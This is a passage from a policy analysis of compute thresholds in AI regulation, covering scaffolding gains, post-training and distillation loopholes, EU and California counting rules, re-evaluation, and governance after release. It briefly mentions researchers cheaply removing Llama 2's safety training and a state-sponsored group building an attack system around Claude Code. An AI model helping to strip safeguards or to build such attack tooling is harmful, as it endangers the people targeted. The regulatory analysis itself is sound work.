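Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs 18 models on a range of agent tasks, often with both a general scaffold and one designed for the test. In some cases, changing the scaffold cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. But the effect depended on the model and the task. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, one scaffold improved some models' results and worsened others'.

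These gains are big enough to matter, but they can't be compared directly with a safety buffer because nobody has worked out how much extra training would have produced them. A gain of 15 points might be equivalent to twice the compute on one test and fifty times on another. The gains are also measured between one working scaffold and another, so they leave out whatever a model gains from having any scaffold at all. The hundredfold saving that Gundlach and colleagues report is in dollars and does not mean that a model performs like one with 100 times more training.

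Some evidence suggests that scaffolded agents reach plateaus too. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) estimates how long a task an agent can handle, measured in human working time. When the evaluators quadrupled the usual token budget for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 to 32 million in the Claude Code scaffold, the preliminary estimate barely changed. This result covers only one model in one scaffold, but a regulator would need measurements like it before trusting a buffer.

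### Getting under the threshold on purpose

Heim and Koessler's claim that training compute is hard to game assumes a fixed algorithm. They regard better algorithms as natural progress rather than evasion. This distinction matters little to a regulator, because the model ends up below the threshold either way.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out, using DeepSeek as its example, that firms with far less compute than their rivals already have a strong incentive to find ways to save compute. A firm that wanted to avoid supervision could use the same methods. Sastry and colleagues concede that scrutiny above a threshold might encourage research into better algorithms, but they think the commercial incentive is already so strong that the law would add little to it.

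A developer could also move compute from pre-training to later stages. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the total. Apart from one small robotics model, the largest addition they knew of was 14 per cent. That had changed within a year. Ord cites reports that xAI used roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training, so Heim and Koessler's rule would leave about half of that model's training compute uncounted. Recital 111 of the EU Act is less vulnerable to this shift because its total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

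Large companies have less reason to avoid a threshold by replacing training with inference. Ruiloba Portilla finds that developers increasingly do the reverse, making models smaller than the standard recipe suggests and training them for longer. This uses more training compute but saves money on every query. A company that stayed under the threshold by relying on longer reasoning would incur the fourteenfold increase in tokens every time a customer asked a question, while someone attacking a single target would incur it only once.

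Even that surcharge may not last. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, notes that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. Ruiloba Portilla's median estimate is that it falls 73-fold per year, though other methods give estimates from 27-fold to 32,000-fold. At the median rate, a task that is fourteen times too expensive would become affordable in less than eight months.

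## Third answer: changes after training need other rules

A safety buffer only helps with improvements of roughly the size a regulator expected. Larger improvements need rules that apply after the first training run. Before writing these rules, a regulator has to decide which computation counts towards the threshold. Heim's advice on this changed within about a year.

### What to count

In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, for three reasons. Scaling laws relate a model's performance to its pre-training compute, so nobody had evidence for a threshold based on a combined total. Fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, too little to matter. Counting it would also be impractical, because developers fine-tune the same model many times and other companies do much of the work. Each of those companies would have to measure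 the compute used for its version, and perhaps report and test the version too.

Reasoning models weakened the first two reasons. These models learn, mostly through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI analysed the change in a 2025 article written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute. Epoch AI believes OpenAI built o1, a later reasoning model, on GPT-4o. On its high setting, o1 scored 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, up from GPT-4o's 48 per cent, and 95 per cent on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, up from 50 per cent. The additional training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and Epoch AI thinks using the same amount for more pre-training would have made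 almost no difference. Part of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer.

Compute for reasoning training was also growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training would go from using a tenth as much compute as pre-training to using the same amount in four to seven months. That fits the roughly even split between the two reported for Grok 4.

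Counting the extra compute doesn't solve the problem that o1 illustrates, though, because a sum gives every operation equal weight, even when an operation of reasoning training improves the model far more than one of pre-training. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds a tenth of that in reasoning training. The total is 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the EU threshold, but the model may have improved as much as o1 did.

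Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", causes a similar difficulty. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. Regulators typically count the compute used to train the student but not the teacher.

### Heim's later advice

By 2025 Heim favoured a broader count. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, an external study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. They would count all computation that contributes directly to updating the weights of the deployed model, whether it happens in pre-training or later. For doubtful cases they propose two questions:

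1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs for training that depend on the model's current state?

If the answer to either question is yes, the computation counts. To limit paperwork, developers could skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20 per cent of training compute, unless the regulator asks about them. The study acknowledges that the field had changed quickly and that its authors would probably have recommended something different a year earlier.

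AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, illustrates the second question. It learned by playing against itself, searching possible continuations to choose each move. The search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, and learning from the result took only about 10^11. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the search produced training examples suited to the model at that point in its training.

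If a user ran the same search during a match, none of its compute would count. The study treats search, repeated sampling and similar techniques as downstream choices that a threshold aimed at model developers doesn't cover. So the compute a scaffold uses can count when its results go back into training, but under both the 2024 and 2025 rules it doesn't count when a customer runs the scaffold around finished weights.

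Erben and colleagues partly defend this gap when they discuss ensembles, which send a question to several models and pick or combine the answers. They argue that an ensemble typically makes better use of abilities its members already have, so if no member has high-impact capabilities, the ensemble probably won't either. This is plausible for a program that picks the best of several answers, but much less convincing for a scaffold that lets a model run code and try again after each failure, because the tools supply something none of the models had.

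They worry more that developers might stop training larger models and keep improving old ones with post-training that takes little compute, so that capability rises while total compute hardly increases. That would "invalidate compute-based governance entirely", though they saw no sign of it happening, since training compute was still growing rapidly. This growth shows that the leading companies had not given up on scale, but it is little evidence of how far somebody else could take an old model with a good scaffold.

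### Does a higher threshold use up the buffer?

The same study recommends raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. It argues that the lower figure would catch too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. Under the more aggressive projections, hundreds of models would pass the lower threshold by 2026. The aim was for regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

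For a fixed level of danger, this would shrink the safety buffer. Suppose a regulator worries about what an unenhanced model trained with 10^26 FLOP can do. If the threshold is 10^25, a model just below it needs an enhancement equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute to reach that level, but if the threshold is 10^26, almost any enhancement is enough. Counting more kinds of compute recovers a little of the loss. If a developer uses as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, the count doubles, so the new threshold is equivalent to 5 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and the buffer shrinks by a factor of five instead of ten.

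Erben and colleagues would reply that a threshold should follow the frontier and that other rules should handle fixed levels of capability. One option they describe sets the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. A model just under that line would need a tenfold gain from enhancements to match the largest model without any. This leaves some buffer, but the buffer moves up every year, and a dangerous ability stays dangerous after the frontier has moved on. They rely on the Commission's power to individually designate smaller models that acquire such an ability, and treat lowering the threshold as a last resort. Raising the threshold therefore increases reliance on a power that the Commission has not publicly used.

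### Modified models and legal loopholes

The rules in force count more compute than Heim and Koessler wanted in 2024. California's SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act also includes compute used to generate synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would exclude this compute if the developer could reuse the data for other models, because the data would then resemble an ordinary dataset.

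The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also cover companies that modify somebody else's model. As a rule of thumb, such a company becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. This spares the thousands of firms that do light fine-tuning, which was Heim and Koessler's practical concern. But a modification that uses less than a third can still greatly improve a model. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model, went from 10 to 71 per cent on a mathematics competition after reinforcement learning that used about a fifth of its base model's pre-training compute. Another company doing the same work on DeepSeek's base model would have stayed under the one-third threshold, and so would a company that only wrote a scaffold.

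Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, proposed a stricter test for the now-rescinded American executive order. They calculated that adding 14.4 per cent to a model's training compute improves its loss by about 2 per cent, enough to be statistically significant. They would therefore count fine-tuning if it used more than 15 per cent of the original training compute. This test would cover the R1-Zero case but would still not cover o1.

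They also go further than Heim did by proposing to count inference compute. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than is optimal for a model's size usually cuts the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. For mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times more cuts it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Under their proposal, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run at 1,000 times the optimal level could count as a 10^26 FLOP model.

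This proposal comes closest to including scaffolding in the threshold, but it loses the early, simple measurement that made training compute attractive. The amount of inference depends on the user and the task, and someone running downloaded weights will not report it. The proposal also covers only inference, and Pistillo and Villalobos list scaffolding itself among the techniques that need further research.

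### Testing the model again

An evaluation can include a scaffold even if the compute count cannot. Heim and Koessler say that evaluators should apply fine-tuning and other enhancements to bring out as much of a model's ability as possible. They want developers to repeat the tests periodically and whenever an enhanced version amounts to a new model family, but not for every small variation.

A new scaffold on old weights would hardly count as a new model family, so in practice the periodic test has to catch it. Heim and Koessler don't specify how often to test. If the test were yearly, a scaffold that appeared the week after one evaluation could be in use for almost a year before the next.

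The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific about the test. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign must evaluate models with systemic risk using state-of-the-art methods for drawing out their abilities, such as adjusting inference compute, scaffolding and tools. Evaluators should try at least as hard as the attackers they are worried about, and should test the model in much the same way as customers are expected to use it. Signatories must also update their risk reports if, for example, new tools or more inference compute materially change what a model can do.

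Under these rules, evaluators would have tested the model behind the hypothetical cybersecurity agent with its tools attached, and might well have noticed the danger. But the rules require this testing only for models with systemic risk, so they would not have covered that model unless the Commission had designated it as one.

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) argues that even for models above the threshold, developers may not be able to keep up with changes made after training. The paper is by nine researchers at Google DeepMind and two at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Heim and Koessler wrote theirs. It calls improvements that don't come from the base model "non-model gains", and scaffolding is one of its main examples. Building a complicated scaffold takes some expertise and inference compute, but groups with few resources have managed it, and anyone can copy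 a method once it is published. Better models also make more elaborate scaffolds worthwhile, so developers have more and more combinations to try before release.

Their examples support only part of the case. Big Sleep, Google's agent for finding software flaws, gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and found a previously unknown vulnerability. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex attack system around Anthropic's Claude Code. These cases show that scaffolds can make models more dangerous, but both used models at or near the frontier, where thresholds are most likely to apply. Goemans and colleagues concede that many well-known demonstrations use such models. Their best evidence about small models is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, which matched OpenAI's o3-mini by repeatedly combining its own candidate answers. That test used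 reasoning problems, so it is weak evidence about hacking.

Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what an actor with a given budget could get out of a model in a given time, instead of what the model can do. An evaluator can finish answering this narrower question. The researchers also suggest that developers watch public leaderboards, code repositories and social media for new techniques, and re-test released models when one appears. For published scaffolds, this would work better than re-testing on a fixed timetable, but it could miss a criminal group's scaffolds, which the group has no reason to publish.

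### Rules for people who build on models

Sastry and colleagues say in their introduction that small-scale uses of compute that pose major risks, such as specialised military AI, probably need other approaches. They also recommend leaving consumer-scale computing alone, to protect privacy and avoid concentrating power. A scaffold running on a few rented chips is therefore outside their scheme partly by design.

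Releasing a model's weights widens this gap. Sastry and colleagues warn that once weights are public, a person with moderate expertise can avoid the large cost of training. That person can also change the model, as researchers did in 2023 when they cheaply removed the safety training from Llama 2, which Meta had released for download.

Goemans and colleagues describe four kinds of governance that could cover what happens after release.

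| Approach | What it would involve | Difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| System governance | Companies whose products far exceed the base model evaluate and safeguard the whole system | Finding those companies among the many that build on models |
| Entity governance | Organisations maintain risk reviews, reporting channels and possibly a licence | Weak against open models and scattered developers; may favour incumbents or become box-ticking |
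| Agent governance | Agents carry identifiers and work within limits on access and behaviour | Needs better tests of how agents behave together |
| Cloud governance | Cloud companies check customers and look for signs of misuse | Privacy law, confidentiality and cost; misuse may not stand out |

How much these would help with the cybersecurity agent depends on who built it. System governance fits well if a security company did, because the company knows what tools it added and can test the finished product, which the model's developer may never see. Most products built on models add little to the models' abilities, so Goemans and colleagues would reserve the heavier duties for the few that add more, particularly in coding, cybersecurity and AI research. DeepMind has an interest in sharing responsibility with its customers, but Goemans and colleagues still expect model developers to test for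 standard scaffolds and tell customers what their tests covered.

If the model's developer built the agent, entity governance could require an internal review before release, however much compute was used to train the model. Legislators would have to choose which organisations to cover. The revenue thresholds in California and New York would exempt a small developer from the heaviest duties there.

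A criminal would ignore both sets of rules. But if the criminal rents chips, compute governance could help in another way, because the cloud company might notice. Sastry and colleagues point out that cloud companies already know how much compute each customer uses. If investigators could trace harmful activity to a particular model, the company hosting it could shut it down.

Noticing the activity beforehand is harder. Executive Order 14110 would have made cloud companies identify foreign customers who bought enough compute to train a 10^26 FLOP model. A scaffolded attack needs far less compute. The ten-million-token job on DeepSeek-R1 described earlier would occupy one A100 chip at top speed for about 40 minutes. Goemans and colleagues doubt that misuse will stand out by its computing pattern alone. They suggest that a cloud company inspect selected logs only when an automated filter flags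 dangerous content and the customer's compute use also jumps. A verified customer with a legitimate purpose would be left alone. They say nobody has investigated in depth whether this is legal, affordable or technically possible for confidential workloads.

None of the four approaches does much to stop a criminal who runs downloaded weights on private hardware. For such cases, Goemans and colleagues turn to measures that help society withstand an attack, such as having companies that make synthetic DNA screen their orders. Sastry and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024 because they expected risky abilities to become achievable with what they called "ungovernable" compute.
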